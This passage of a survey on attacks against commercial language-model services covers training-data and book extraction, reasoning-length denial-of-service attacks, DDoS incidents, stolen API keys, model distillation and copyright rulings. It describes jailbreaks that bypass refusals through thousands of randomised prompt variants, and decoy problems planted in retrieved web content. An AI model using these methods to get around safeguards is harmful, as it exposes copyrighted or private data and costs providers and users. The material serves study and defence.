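An outsider testing a commercial service sees only the text it returns and how long that text takes to arrive. The provider usually keeps the training data secret, may run undisclosed filters, and can change the model at any time. Researchers therefore need an indirect way to tell whether an answer contains memorised text. They can easily count the tokens in an answer, but they cannot see how much load producing it puts on the provider's servers.

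### Training data from ChatGPT

Asking a model to continue a passage is a poor way to extract training data from chatbots, which developers have trained to reply to messages instead. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues measured the difference on two OpenAI models that customers could query but not download. They prompted gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which still continued whatever text it received, with five-token snippets of Wikipedia. At least 0.85% of the tokens it generated belonged to passages of 50 or more tokens that also appeared on the web. When they adapted the prompts for gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model behind ChatGPT, the share was 0.02%, lower than for an open model with 1.3 billion parameters.

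Nasr and colleagues found that chat training had hidden a model's memorised training data without removing it from the weights. When they gave the model an endlessly repetitive task, it sometimes stopped after a few hundred repetitions and began to generate text in the style of ordinary web pages. Much of this text was nonsense, but some was copied from the training data. Copied text made up about 3% of tokens, 150 times the rate in the model's normal answers.

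To show that these passages were training data, the researchers merged four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte dataset and indexed it to find exact matches quickly. They counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched and the text was not trivially repetitive. To set this length, they measured how much newer news articles overlapped with older text by chance. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that figure.

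Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 different passages of training data with $200 worth of queries. The longest, from a website's terms of service, had over 4,000 characters. Others included complete poems, a Bitcoin address and personal details of dozens of people. More than 93% of the passages turned up only once, which suggests that many more remained to be found. The researchers estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as much.

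Even so, an outsider probably finds only part of what a model has memorised. The researchers could check this on an open model with 6 billion parameters. They generated several hundred billion tokens from generic prompts, and the output contained only a little over a third of the passages that the model was known to complete when given their opening words.

The check against web text can confirm only passages that were already public, so a memorised private document that appeared nowhere else would have counted as new text. The attacker also could not control which passages the model produced. Someone looking for one person's phone number would have had to search through everything the model generated, with no guarantee that it was there.

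Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023 and reported it to OpenAI on 30 August. They gave the company 90 days to deal with it before publishing. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried.

### Books from four production models

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract particular books, whereas the ChatGPT attack released whatever the model happened to generate. In August and September 2025, they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They chose 13 books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. Eleven were still under copyright in the United States.

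In the first phase, the researchers gave the model part of a book's opening and asked it to continue word for word. They counted the attempt as a success if one unbroken run of matching words covered at least 60% of the withheld text. Gemini and Grok complied with the plain request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent up to 10,000 versions of the request, with random changes to spelling, capitals and word order, until one worked. This is a simple form of jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards.

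In the second phase, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue. They supplied no more text from the book, so everything after the opening came from the model. They stopped when the model refused or signalled the end of the book, or when they had used up their request budget.

The outputs were too long and uneven for a simple exact match, so Ahmed and colleagues calculated what they call near-verbatim recall:

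1. Find the runs of words that the output and the book share, in the same order.
2. Join runs that are at most 2 words apart, then discard any with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. Join the remaining runs if they are at most 10 words apart, then discard any with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. Divide the number of matching words that are left by the number of words in the book.

The joining steps also require the gaps in the two texts to have similar lengths. Words inside the gaps and passages that appear in the wrong place do not count. The score therefore tends to be too low. GPT-4.1 generated scenes for *A Game of Thrones* that followed the original's characters and plot, yet scored exactly 0% because no matching passage was long enough.

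The next table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book. The costs cover only the second phase.

| Model | Versions of the request needed | Requests to continue | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no jailbreak | 171 | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | no jailbreak | 52 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
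| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most combinations of model and book gave 10% or less, so 95.8% is close to the top of the range. That figure also comes from a single run, with settings the researchers chose to get as much text as possible.

A low percentage can still amount to thousands of words. GPT-4.1's 4.0% was about 3,200 words, and Grok's 1.3% of the much longer *A Game of Thrones* was about 3,700.

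As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and every model failed the first phase. One control book is a weaker check than the matched comparisons researchers have run on open models, but a model is extremely unlikely to generate thousands of words of a novel by chance. All four models also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel from the same pirated collection as the other books.

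### Why the four models differed

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of how much each model had memorised, because they used different settings for each model and the services interfered with the extraction in different ways.

GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. Its refusals were inconsistent, and the same request could succeed when sent again later. The researchers extracted more text by restarting at each chapter with its first sentence and retrying after refusals. The model had evidently memorised more than 4.0% of the book, but its refusals had prevented the researchers from extracting the additional text.

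Claude's refusals depended on the length of each reply, and the researchers avoided them by asking for 250 tokens at a time instead of 1,000. Gemini sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about copyrighted material, which became less of a problem after they reduced the model's reasoning allowance and reworded the request. The amount of text they got from the Harry Potter book varied greatly across nine combinations of two settings that discourage repetition. Grok refused to continue only once, partway through *1984*, but server errors ended some of its other runs early.

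A provider can greatly reduce what a particular procedure extracts without removing anything from the model's weights. A high extraction score also does not prove that a model has memorised more than its competitors, since testers may have found better attack settings for that model.

The researchers told the four companies about their results on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface. On 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the safeguards on the models that replaced them.

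Extracting a novel from Claude costs $120, far more than buying a copy. The results matter less for piracy than for copyright law, where judges have had to consider whether models can output protected text.

These tests also provide little evidence about whether private records can be extracted. A famous novel is likely to be in the training data many times, in full copies and in quotations, and the researcher knows how it begins and can compare the output with the original. Someone trying to extract a letter that was on one web page would normally have neither its opening nor a copy to check against. The model would also probably have seen the letter too few times to memorise it, as with the rarely repeated links in the GPT-2 experiment.

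The ChatGPT attack is more relevant to privacy because it released personal details that nobody had asked for. But Nasr and colleagues did not know how often those details appeared in OpenAI's data, so their results cannot show how likely a commercial model is to release a record that appears only once in its training data.

### Searching for long answers through a public interface

Researchers can study denial of service without knowing the training data. Most services report how many tokens they generated, so an outsider can test whether a prompt produces an unusually long answer.

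Li and colleagues used this count to guide ThinkTrap, their trial-and-error search. Even a 20-token prompt can take more forms than anyone could test, so they described each prompt by only 20 numbers. A fixed random calculation turned these numbers into a prompt, using the vocabulary of a public model. ThinkTrap sent a batch of prompts to the service, kept those with the longest answers and tried new prompts with similar numbers.

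The tests ran in June and July 2025 on eight models, reached through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. The paper lists four of the models as proprietary, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of OpenAI's reasoning models; the other four were open. The tests stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens and allowed each search between 10,000 and 100,000 output tokens.

A search using 10,000 tokens was enough to find a prompt that reached the output limit on Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and two other models. It cost about 10 cents on Gemini and 2 cents on DeepSeek-R1. For the other four models, the search took up to 100,000 tokens. Prompts that worked on one small model usually produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models, so an attacker would have to repeat the search for each target. The prompts transferred better to models that developers had fine-tuned on the same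 DeepSeek data.

A budget of 10,000 tokens allows only two answers of 4,096 tokens, so the search must have found a long one almost immediately. This may be due as much to the models as to the search. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 generated an average of 18,136 tokens on problems from a school mathematics competition. By that standard, 4,096 tokens is not many, though it is a lot for a meaningless 20-token prompt.

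Li and colleagues measured the paper's most alarming result, a fall in throughput to 1% of normal, on their own servers rather than on these services. Their introduction describes a machine with 16 Ascend processors, but the detailed results are for one with four consumer RTX 2080 Ti cards. That second server ran a small model with 8 billion parameters and received ten attack prompts a minute. It ran out of memory after about 80 of them, and many requests then failed.

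This server had very little capacity. It slowed down considerably even when the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens. Ten such answers a minute come to only about 43 tokens a second, a load that a few ordinary users could produce. The experiment shows how a small private installation can fail, but it is a poor model of a large provider.

### Short puzzles that take a long time to solve

A search for attack prompts that waits for complete answers slows down as the prompts improve, because better prompts take longer to answer. Liu and colleagues designed ReasoningBomb to avoid this. They trained a language model to write short logic puzzles and rewarded it for puzzles predicted to cause long reasoning. A small network made this prediction from the internal state of an open model after it had processed the puzzle. Each prediction took about 0.2 milliseconds, whereas generating the full answer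 took between 23 and 191 seconds. The trained attacker could then write puzzles for services without access to their internals.

The best version of the attack produced an average of 18,759 tokens across ten models. Liu and colleagues describe this as six to seven times the output of ordinary requests, but the ratio depends on which requests count as ordinary. The attack answers were 16 times as long as answers to short factual questions and 4.4 times as long as answers to everyday reasoning questions, and averaging the answer lengths for those two sets gives the reported figure. They were only 1.6 times as long as answers to the competition problems.

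Seven of the ten models were open. The next table gives the average number of generated tokens for the three commercial ones.

| Model | Short factual questions | Everyday reasoning questions | Competition mathematics | ReasoningBomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 4,253 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 1,505 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 2,411 | 11,534 | 21,646 |

GPT-5 generated far fewer tokens than the other two on both the competition problems and the attack prompts. A provider can apparently reduce its exposure to these attacks by training a model to reason more briefly, although the table does not show whether GPT-5's answers were as good.

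AutoDoS, an older attack that builds long, elaborate prompts, sometimes produced longer answers than ReasoningBomb. It made Claude generate 32,285 tokens and GPT-5 generate 8,460. But its prompts averaged 5,215 tokens, while the ReasoningBomb puzzles averaged 181 and looked much more like something a real user might send.

Liu and colleagues estimated the effect on other users by simulating one server with eight processors. When answers could run to about 32,000 tokens, 1% malicious traffic took up 20.7% of the computing time. But the simulated server handled one request at a time, without continuous batching, so the simulation probably overstates how long other users would wait on a modern system with room in its cache.

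### Planted problems and inefficient characters

An attacker who pays for every token has a reason to stop, but OverThink, an attack that Kumar and colleagues published in 2025, can shift the cost to someone else. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the attacker plants demanding decoy problems in material that an application retrieves for its model, such as a web page. The model works on the decoys while answering an innocent user's question, so the application's owner pays for the extra reasoning and the user waits longer.

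OverThink's measured strength varies widely across later tests. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a version of it made Claude 4.5 generate 10,754 tokens, GPT-5 11,301 and Gemini 3 5,415, which is 7 to 27 times the length of the models' answers to short factual questions. Mou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking*, found increases of only 1.05 to 3.22 times on four other commercial models.

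Part of the gap comes from the ordinary questions, because Mou and colleagues used 210 tasks in mathematics, programming and general instructions, which often need long answers even without the attack. The two groups also seem to have implemented the attack differently, since the prompts averaged 1,355 tokens in the first set of tests and between about 420 and 1,070 in the second. An overhead measured with one set of questions and one version of the attack therefore can't be generalized to the attack as a whole.

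Mou and colleagues developed RolePlay, an attack in which the attacker asks the model to play an inefficient character. Models tend to stay in an assigned role, so a model playing an anxious beginner who checks everything repeatedly may reason and write the same way. One language model first analyses the task, and another writes a character description to suit it. The attacker then places this description before the real question.

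The next table compares RolePlay with OverThink and ExtendAttack, the attack based on trivial decoding tasks, on the commercial models. The numbers are average generated tokens, including reasoning tokens.

| Model | No attack | OverThink | ExtendAttack | RolePlay | Increase with RolePlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4,017 | 4,225 | 8,605 | 22,270 | 5.54× |
| GPT-5 nano | 3,340 | 6,555 | 9,118 | 8,478 | 2.54× |
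| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,936 | 4,231 | 6,949 | 14,785 | 7.64× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4,445 | 14,364 | 19,422 | 22,510 | 5.06× |

The largest relative increase in a single answer was from 106 tokens to 22,010, or about 208 times. The ratio is largest when the normal answer is very short. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answers to primary-school arithmetic problems became 17 times as long, while answers to competition problems became only 2.7 times as long. But the attack added about 22,000 tokens to the arithmetic answers and 23,500 to the competition answers, so the provider's extra work was nearly the same.

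The attack lengthened the visible answer as well as the hidden reasoning. On Qwen 3.5 Plus, reasoning grew by about half, while the visible answer grew from 374 tokens to 16,848. Capping only the reasoning tokens would have had little effect there.

*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searches for a 20-token prefix that makes a model start its answer with a short, doubtful phrase. The attack also aims to keep the model uncertain and to make later reasoning steps refer back to that phrase. A short opening is easier to induce than thousands of tokens of planned output, and further expressions of doubt then lengthen the answer.

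The largest increase was in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that the researchers ran themselves. Its answers to simple arithmetic problems became 31.5 times as long, growing from 424 tokens to 13,346. On the same problems, the answers of two other open models became 3.3 and 7.8 times as long. These figures come from a version of the attack that needs access to the model's weights. A version that doesn't need them made the DeepSeek model's answers 18.5 times as long.

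Long answers from the DeepSeek model were often wrong. On a set of competition-style problems, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 16.4%, mainly because it reached the token limit before giving a final answer. An accuracy test would reveal this attack only if the test included the attacker's prompts.

### From a long answer to an outage

None of these studies reports an outage of a commercial service, and an ethical test would be unlikely to cause one. Li and colleagues kept their queries within the services' published rules and normal patterns of use, and told the providers about their findings in October 2025. Liu and colleagues also limited their tests to avoid disrupting public systems. Mou and colleagues based their main results on token counts because network delays and the provider's scheduling make response times unreliable.

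Outsiders cannot tell from a token count whether an attack would cause an outage, because they do not know, for example, how many copies of a model are running, how much spare capacity there is and how the provider shares it among customers. Miao and colleagues tested the effect of long answers on their own server, with 20 requests a minute. When 10% of the requests were attacks, the number running at once rose from about 2 to 17. But the attack used only 17% of the cache, and the average wait for the first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, which no user would notice. This fits the finding that long answers do limited harm until the cache fills up.

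A rough calculation suggests that an attacker using one account would add little to the load on a large service. Li and colleagues describe ten requests a minute as a typical limit for one account. At that rate, with 4,096 tokens per answer, an account would generate about 413 million tokens in a week. They list a weekly use of 88.8 billion tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, presumably counting only requests that went through OpenRouter. The attacker would add less than 0.5% to that total and pay about $4,100 at the listed price of $10 per million output tokens.

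The same attack would increase traffic proportionally more for less popular models. It would add about 21% to the weekly traffic of a small DeepSeek model and cost about $8. For Lumimaid, which handles just 12.4 million tokens a week, it would amount to 33 times the normal traffic. Even this would not necessarily cause an outage, because a host can add machines or refuse requests. Still, a small provider with little spare capacity is more vulnerable to a single determined customer than Google is.

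An attacker could open more accounts, use free access or find prompts that produce much longer answers. Answers of 32,000 tokens would create about eight times as much work for the same number of requests. Against the largest services, the attacker would probably still need many accounts, and the attack would begin to resemble the floods of requests that providers already try to block.

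## Recorded attacks, outages, data leaks and court findings

An attack, a popular new feature or an engineer's mistake can stop a chatbot from answering, and users see much the same error message in each case. The company has logs that could help identify the cause, but usually publishes only a few sentences about them.

### ChatGPT in November 2023

Shortly after noon Pacific time on 8 November 2023, OpenAI began investigating outages of ChatGPT and of its API, the interface through which developers' programs send requests. Its incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), lists a fix at 12:41, but the outages were continuing at 17:23. At 19:49, OpenAI attributed them to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". It closed the incident the next day, about 25 hours after opening it.

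OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had blamed demand, saying that people were using the features just announced at the company's developer conference far more than expected and that more instability was likely, according to The Decoder's *DDoS attack hits ChatGPT and OpenAI's API* (2023). Demand and an attack may both have contributed, since a service already near capacity needs little extra traffic to fail. The two are also hard to tell apart. OpenAI's engineers mistook the legitimate traffic at ChatGPT's launch for a DDoS attack, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

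On Telegram, a group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility for the attack and gave OpenAI's support for Israel as its reason. It also named the botnet (a network of hijacked machines) it had used, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI Scrambles To Fix ChatGPT Outage After It Gets Slammed*. The group did carry out DDoS attacks, and in October 2024 US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running it. But anyone can claim responsibility for an outage already in the news, and OpenAI did not name an attacker in its log. A DDoS attack probably contributed to the outage, but the attacker's identity is less certain. It is also unclear from the log whether the hostile traffic reached a model.

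### DeepSeek in January 2025

The attacks on the Chinese company DeepSeek are better documented because outside firms were monitoring the traffic. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Just after midnight on 28 January, Beijing time, it announced large-scale malicious attacks on its online services. It did not specify the type of attack or who was responsible, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025). The disruption lasted several days.

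Three Chinese security companies reported on the attacks on DeepSeek. NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) gives exact times and addresses. XLab gave its findings to the state-run newspaper Global Times, which published them in *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* and *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025). 360 described the attacks to Huanqiu, the newspaper's Chinese edition.

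| January 2025 | Observation | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 6, 7 and 13 | Suspected floods of web requests sent through proxies | XLab |
| 20 | Reflection attack on the chat service | NSFOCUS, XLab |
| 22 to 26 | Reflection attacks, with a few proxy floods | XLab |
| 25, 26 and 27 | Three attacks on the API, lasting 35 minutes on average | NSFOCUS |
| 27 to 28 | Many more proxy floods; DeepSeek moves to new network addresses | 360 |
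| 28, afternoon | New attacks on the website, API and chat service, lasting over 30 minutes on average | NSFOCUS |
| 30 | At least two botnets join; attack commands rise more than 100-fold from 28 January | XLab |

In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small requests to other people's servers and forges the victim's address as the sender's, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. NSFOCUS identified several kinds of server that the attackers used this way, including ones that set computers' clocks. According to Cloudflare (2026), one kind, which answers directory queries, sends replies tens to hundreds of times the size of the request.

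Network engineers call this amplification, but it multiplies the amount of data, not the computation per prompt. The packets contain no prompts, so they never reach a language model. The reflection attacks on DeepSeek were therefore purely volumetric. A proxy flood relays web requests through many other machines, and those requests could in principle carry prompts.

The three companies' observations largely agree. All three recorded reflection attacks by 20 January, and both XLab and 360 saw botnets join on 30 January. The two Global Times reports differ on whether the campaign began with reflection attacks or suspected proxy floods. All three companies sell security products, but they are unlikely to have all invented the same attacks.

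It is unclear how much of the outage the attacks caused. The three attacks that NSFOCUS recorded on the API before DeepSeek's announcement lasted about an hour and three-quarters in total, but the API's developer platform was still unavailable on the evening of 28 January. NSFOCUS may have missed some attacks, and recovery takes time. However, DeepSeek was also gaining users very quickly, and its app had just reached the top of Apple's US download chart. Ordinary demand probably caused part of the disruption.

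NSFOCUS concluded that a professional team was likely responsible, because the attackers chose their targets and timing well and quickly followed DeepSeek to its new addresses. This is weak evidence, because anyone can look up a public website's current address, and an attack program can do so automatically. According to 360, the botnets that joined on 30 January belonged to gangs that sell DDoS attacks. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) puts the price of renting part of Aisuru, a very large botnet, at a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

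NSFOCUS traced 20% of the attack infrastructure to the United States, 17% to Britain and 9% to Australia. These locations do little to identify the attackers, because reflection attacks send traffic from servers whose owners are usually uninvolved, and botnets consist of other people's computers.

### Counts from companies that sell protection

Companies such as Cloudflare filter hostile traffic for their customers and publish how many attacks they have blocked. They have a commercial interest in making the threat look large, but they see far more traffic than anyone else. Cloudflare says its network protects more than a fifth of the web.

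Yoachimik and Pacheco reported that web-request DDoS traffic against AI companies rose by as much as 347% in September 2025, to about 4.5 times the previous month's level. This was the highest of several spikes in a sample of leading generative AI services. They gave no number of attacks or requests, so the earlier level may have been very low. Across all of Cloudflare's customers, the number of web-request attacks fell by 41% that quarter.

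Yoachimik and Pacheco mention two other events in September, a British poll on the economic risks of AI and a legal review of its use in government, but offer no evidence that either prompted the attacks.

Cloudflare's totals for 2026 cover all industries. The number of network-layer attacks, which flood a target with packets instead of complete web requests, rose steeply:

| Quarter | Network-layer attacks blocked by Cloudflare |
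|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 5.9 million |
| January to March 2026 | 10.0 million |
| April to June 2026 | 13.2 million |
| July to September 2026 | 18.2 million |

The number of attacks roughly tripled in a year, but many were small. In the latest quarter, attacks under ten minutes and below one gigabit per second rose 208%, while those above a thousand gigabits per second fell from 805 to 251, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026). The volume of hostile web requests hardly changed. Cloudflare blocked 14.4 trillion in the third quarter, compared with an average of 14.8 trillion per quarter in the first two.

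The Hacker News lists media, information technology, gambling, computer software and telecommunications as the most targeted industries. AI companies are not listed separately and may be spread across two or three of these categories, so it is unclear from the totals whether attackers are singling them out.

Radware, another mitigation company, reported 110.6% more web DDoS mitigations in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Radware finds web DDoS attacks doubled as the patch window turns negative* (2026) includes a projection that 2026 will end 166% above 2025 if this pace continues. The article's other figures contradict this. Mitigations in the first half of 2026 came to nearly 83% of the 2025 total, so a second half at the same level would bring 2026 to 166% of that total, an increase of 66%.

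All these statistics cover only traffic that the companies recognise as hostile, so they probably leave out computationally heavy prompts from paying customers. Changes in the counts may therefore not show whether resource-consumption attacks are becoming more common.

### Three outages on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within about an hour and a half. The table combines times and explanations from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

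| Service | Errors began (UTC) | Company's explanation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | An infrastructure issue | 16:16 |
| Grok | 13:30 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis | After about three and a half hours for some services |
| ChatGPT and Codex | About 14:43 | A routing error | Fix at 15:17, followed by a second period of errors |

None of the three companies blamed an attack. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, apologised to "compute partners" affected by the failure in Memphis, so one fault may have disrupted several services. But Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause, and CircleID notes that Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare had reported no major failures at the time. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no problem.

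Counting every outage as an attack would have given three attacks that morning, and smaller failures are routine. DeepSeek had another partial outage on 14 October 2026 and was still looking for the cause when International Business Times' *DeepSeek Down?* (2026) covered it. The article cites one tracking service that counted 12 incidents in 30 days, totalling 67 minutes of disruption, but it also cites a single incident on 1 October that lasted two hours and 45 minutes. Trackers evidently measure different things, so even the amount of downtime is uncertain.

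Companies may have reasons not to admit to an attack, as Andriani (2026) argues in *If it looks like a DDoS attack* about later outages at Microsoft, several American banks and the US Federal Aviation Administration. An attack raises awkward questions from regulators, investors and customers, whereas a "technical issue" sounds routine. Andriani runs a company that sells DDoS testing, but the point is reasonable. Conversely, a company that has run out of processors may prefer to blame attackers.

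One of Andriani's own examples shows that a faulty machine can produce a flood without any attacker, so the symptoms are weak evidence of an attack. According to US officials, the aviation agency's network equipment became overloaded after a newly installed router began making about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The agency's head said that this did not fully explain the failure.

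None of the companies in these incidents attributed an outage to prompts that require a lot of computation. This is only weak evidence that attacks using such prompts are rare, because an operator could easily mistake one for heavy use and would not have to publish the details if it recognized the attack.

### Running up someone else's bill

Developers identify their programs to an AI service with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. An attacker with a stolen key can send expensive prompts while the key's owner pays for the tokens.

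In May 2024, the security company Sysdig described intruders who had broken into a cloud customer's system through a known software flaw, stolen its credentials and used them to access language models. Sysdig named this "LLMjacking" and estimated that in the worst case, with attackers using the maximum the account allowed, it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used its customers' stolen keys to reach OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft and had sold the access to others.

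The thieves in these cases wanted the models' answers, so they had no interest in bringing the service down. They can still cause a denial of service for the account owner, whose application stops working once they have used up the account's rate limit or budget, while the provider's other customers notice no disruption.

Any company that stores API keys can leak them. The Hacker News reported in October 2026 that a breach at OpenCode, which makes a coding tool, may have exposed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An operator that notices the unusual spending in time can stop abuse of a leaked key by cancelling it.

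### Copying a model through its answers

Model stealing, one of the older concerns, is now a subject of dispute between companies and governments. Its modern form is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. AI companies often use distillation legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), but Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its models without permission. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

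On 30 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning tokens. These are more useful to a competitor than the final answers because they contain intermediate steps that a new model could learn to imitate. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got the model to reproduce it as plain text in another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that they did not break the company's encryption or get into a database. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw that allowed this.

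OpenAI first noticed the activity in early July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, and by 28 July, when it shut the campaign down, there were 15,000 suspicious users. An average of four prompts per user over two days would not trigger any ordinary rate limit. The campaign Anthropic described averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which is still modest if they were spread over weeks or months.

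The traffic would not have slowed the service either, since 16,000 prompts over two days is about one every 11 seconds. Someone who wants to copy a model tries to avoid attention, so monitoring for overload will not detect the theft.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. It published no technical evidence and told CyberScoop it was withholding further information for security reasons. The claim may well be true, but OpenAI and Moonshot are competitors, and outsiders cannot check it.

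The US government had made broader accusations three weeks earlier, in an advisory that the NSA issued with the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency. The advisory named six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax. It is more specific than OpenAI's post. It lists the American models each company targeted and how the companies disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

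It is also unclear whether distillation is illegal, even where it breaks a provider's terms of service. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that a trade secret has to be secret, and anyone with an account can obtain a model's ordinary answers. It adds that the case would be different if someone obtained complete reasoning that the provider does not make public. The campaign OpenAI describes was an attempt to obtain such reasoning, so OpenAI could have a stronger legal claim than it would over the mass copying of answers.

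### Leaks from ordinary software faults

Two well-known data leaks at AI companies had nothing to do with memorisation. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. It traced the fault to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch account data from a general-purpose cache, unrelated to the KV cache. If a user's request was cancelled at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next person to use it could receive that reply.

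The same fault may have shown other users the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The details included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

Researchers at the security company Wiz found the second leak in January 2025, while floods of attack traffic were hitting DeepSeek. One of DeepSeek's databases was open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported the problem. The exposure resulted from the missing password and did not depend on the attack.

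Both leaks exposed recent, private information about identifiable customers, and an intruder would not have had to guess which parts were genuine. In that respect they were worse than most of the training-data leakage researchers have demonstrated, but they were easier to end because neither company had to change a model's weights.

### Whether a model contains its training text

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached different answers, within a week of each other, on whether a trained model is itself a copy of works in its training data.

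In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image-generating model Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claims about training and outputs during the trial, but continued to argue that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into Britain by making the model available there. The High Court rejected this argument on 4 November. It accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, such as a file of model weights. But it held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy, because they had never stored any of Getty's pictures and were the product of patterns the model had learned from those pictures.

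GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT had output the lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts and only reflect what they have learned from the whole dataset, and that users were responsible for what their prompts produced.

The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments on 11 November. It found that the lyrics were too long and too distinctive for the match to be a coincidence, so the models must have memorised them. It held that the memorised lyrics were a copy under copyright law, even though someone has to enter a prompt to see them. It also held that the outputs were a further infringement, for which OpenAI was responsible. German law allows companies to copy works for analysis, but the court decided that this exception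 does not cover a lasting copy inside the finished model.

The judgments conflict less than they may seem to, because the claims and the laws differed. GEMA showed the court memorised text that the model had produced. Getty's remaining claim was that the weights were an infringing copy because making them in Britain would have involved unlawful copying, whether or not they still held any pictures. The High Court later gave Getty permission to appeal, and the Munich ruling was also open to appeal.

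There are good technical arguments both for and against the claim that a model's weights contain its training data. Those who deny it can point out that the weights have room for only a tiny part of the training text, and that the model contains no file that anyone could open and read. The text appears only when the model generates it, and the chance of that is negligible for many memorised passages.

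The information needed to reproduce a memorised passage must be stored somewhere. If a model gives a 50-token passage a probability of one half, a compression program that uses the model needs only one bit beyond the model itself to store the passage. Llama 3.1 70B gave at least this probability to passages covering 43% of the first Harry Potter book. For 50 tokens of new prose from the more recent books in the matched comparison, the program would need about 70 bits or more. Most of the difference comes from what the model's weights have retained of the Harry Potter book.

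This supports the Munich court's reasoning for some texts, but not a general rule that models contain whatever they were trained on, since the same model had memorised almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*. A court therefore needs evidence about the particular work and model. Researchers produced such evidence for whole books in commercial chatbots two months after these rulings. A court would also have to decide how to treat passages that a model has memorised but would practically never output.

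Whether a model's weights count as a copy of the text it has memorised affects what a provider has to do. If only the outputs can infringe copyright, a filter that reliably blocks memorised text would be enough. If the weights are a copy, the provider infringes even when the filter works, and anyone who downloads the model may too.

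## Trials of defences against training-data leakage

A model cannot memorise text that is not in its training data, so the first defence is to clean that data. Developers can also change the training procedure, alter the finished model, or check its answers before users see them. Defences that act later are usually easier to add, but also easier for an attacker to avoid.

### Removing personal data

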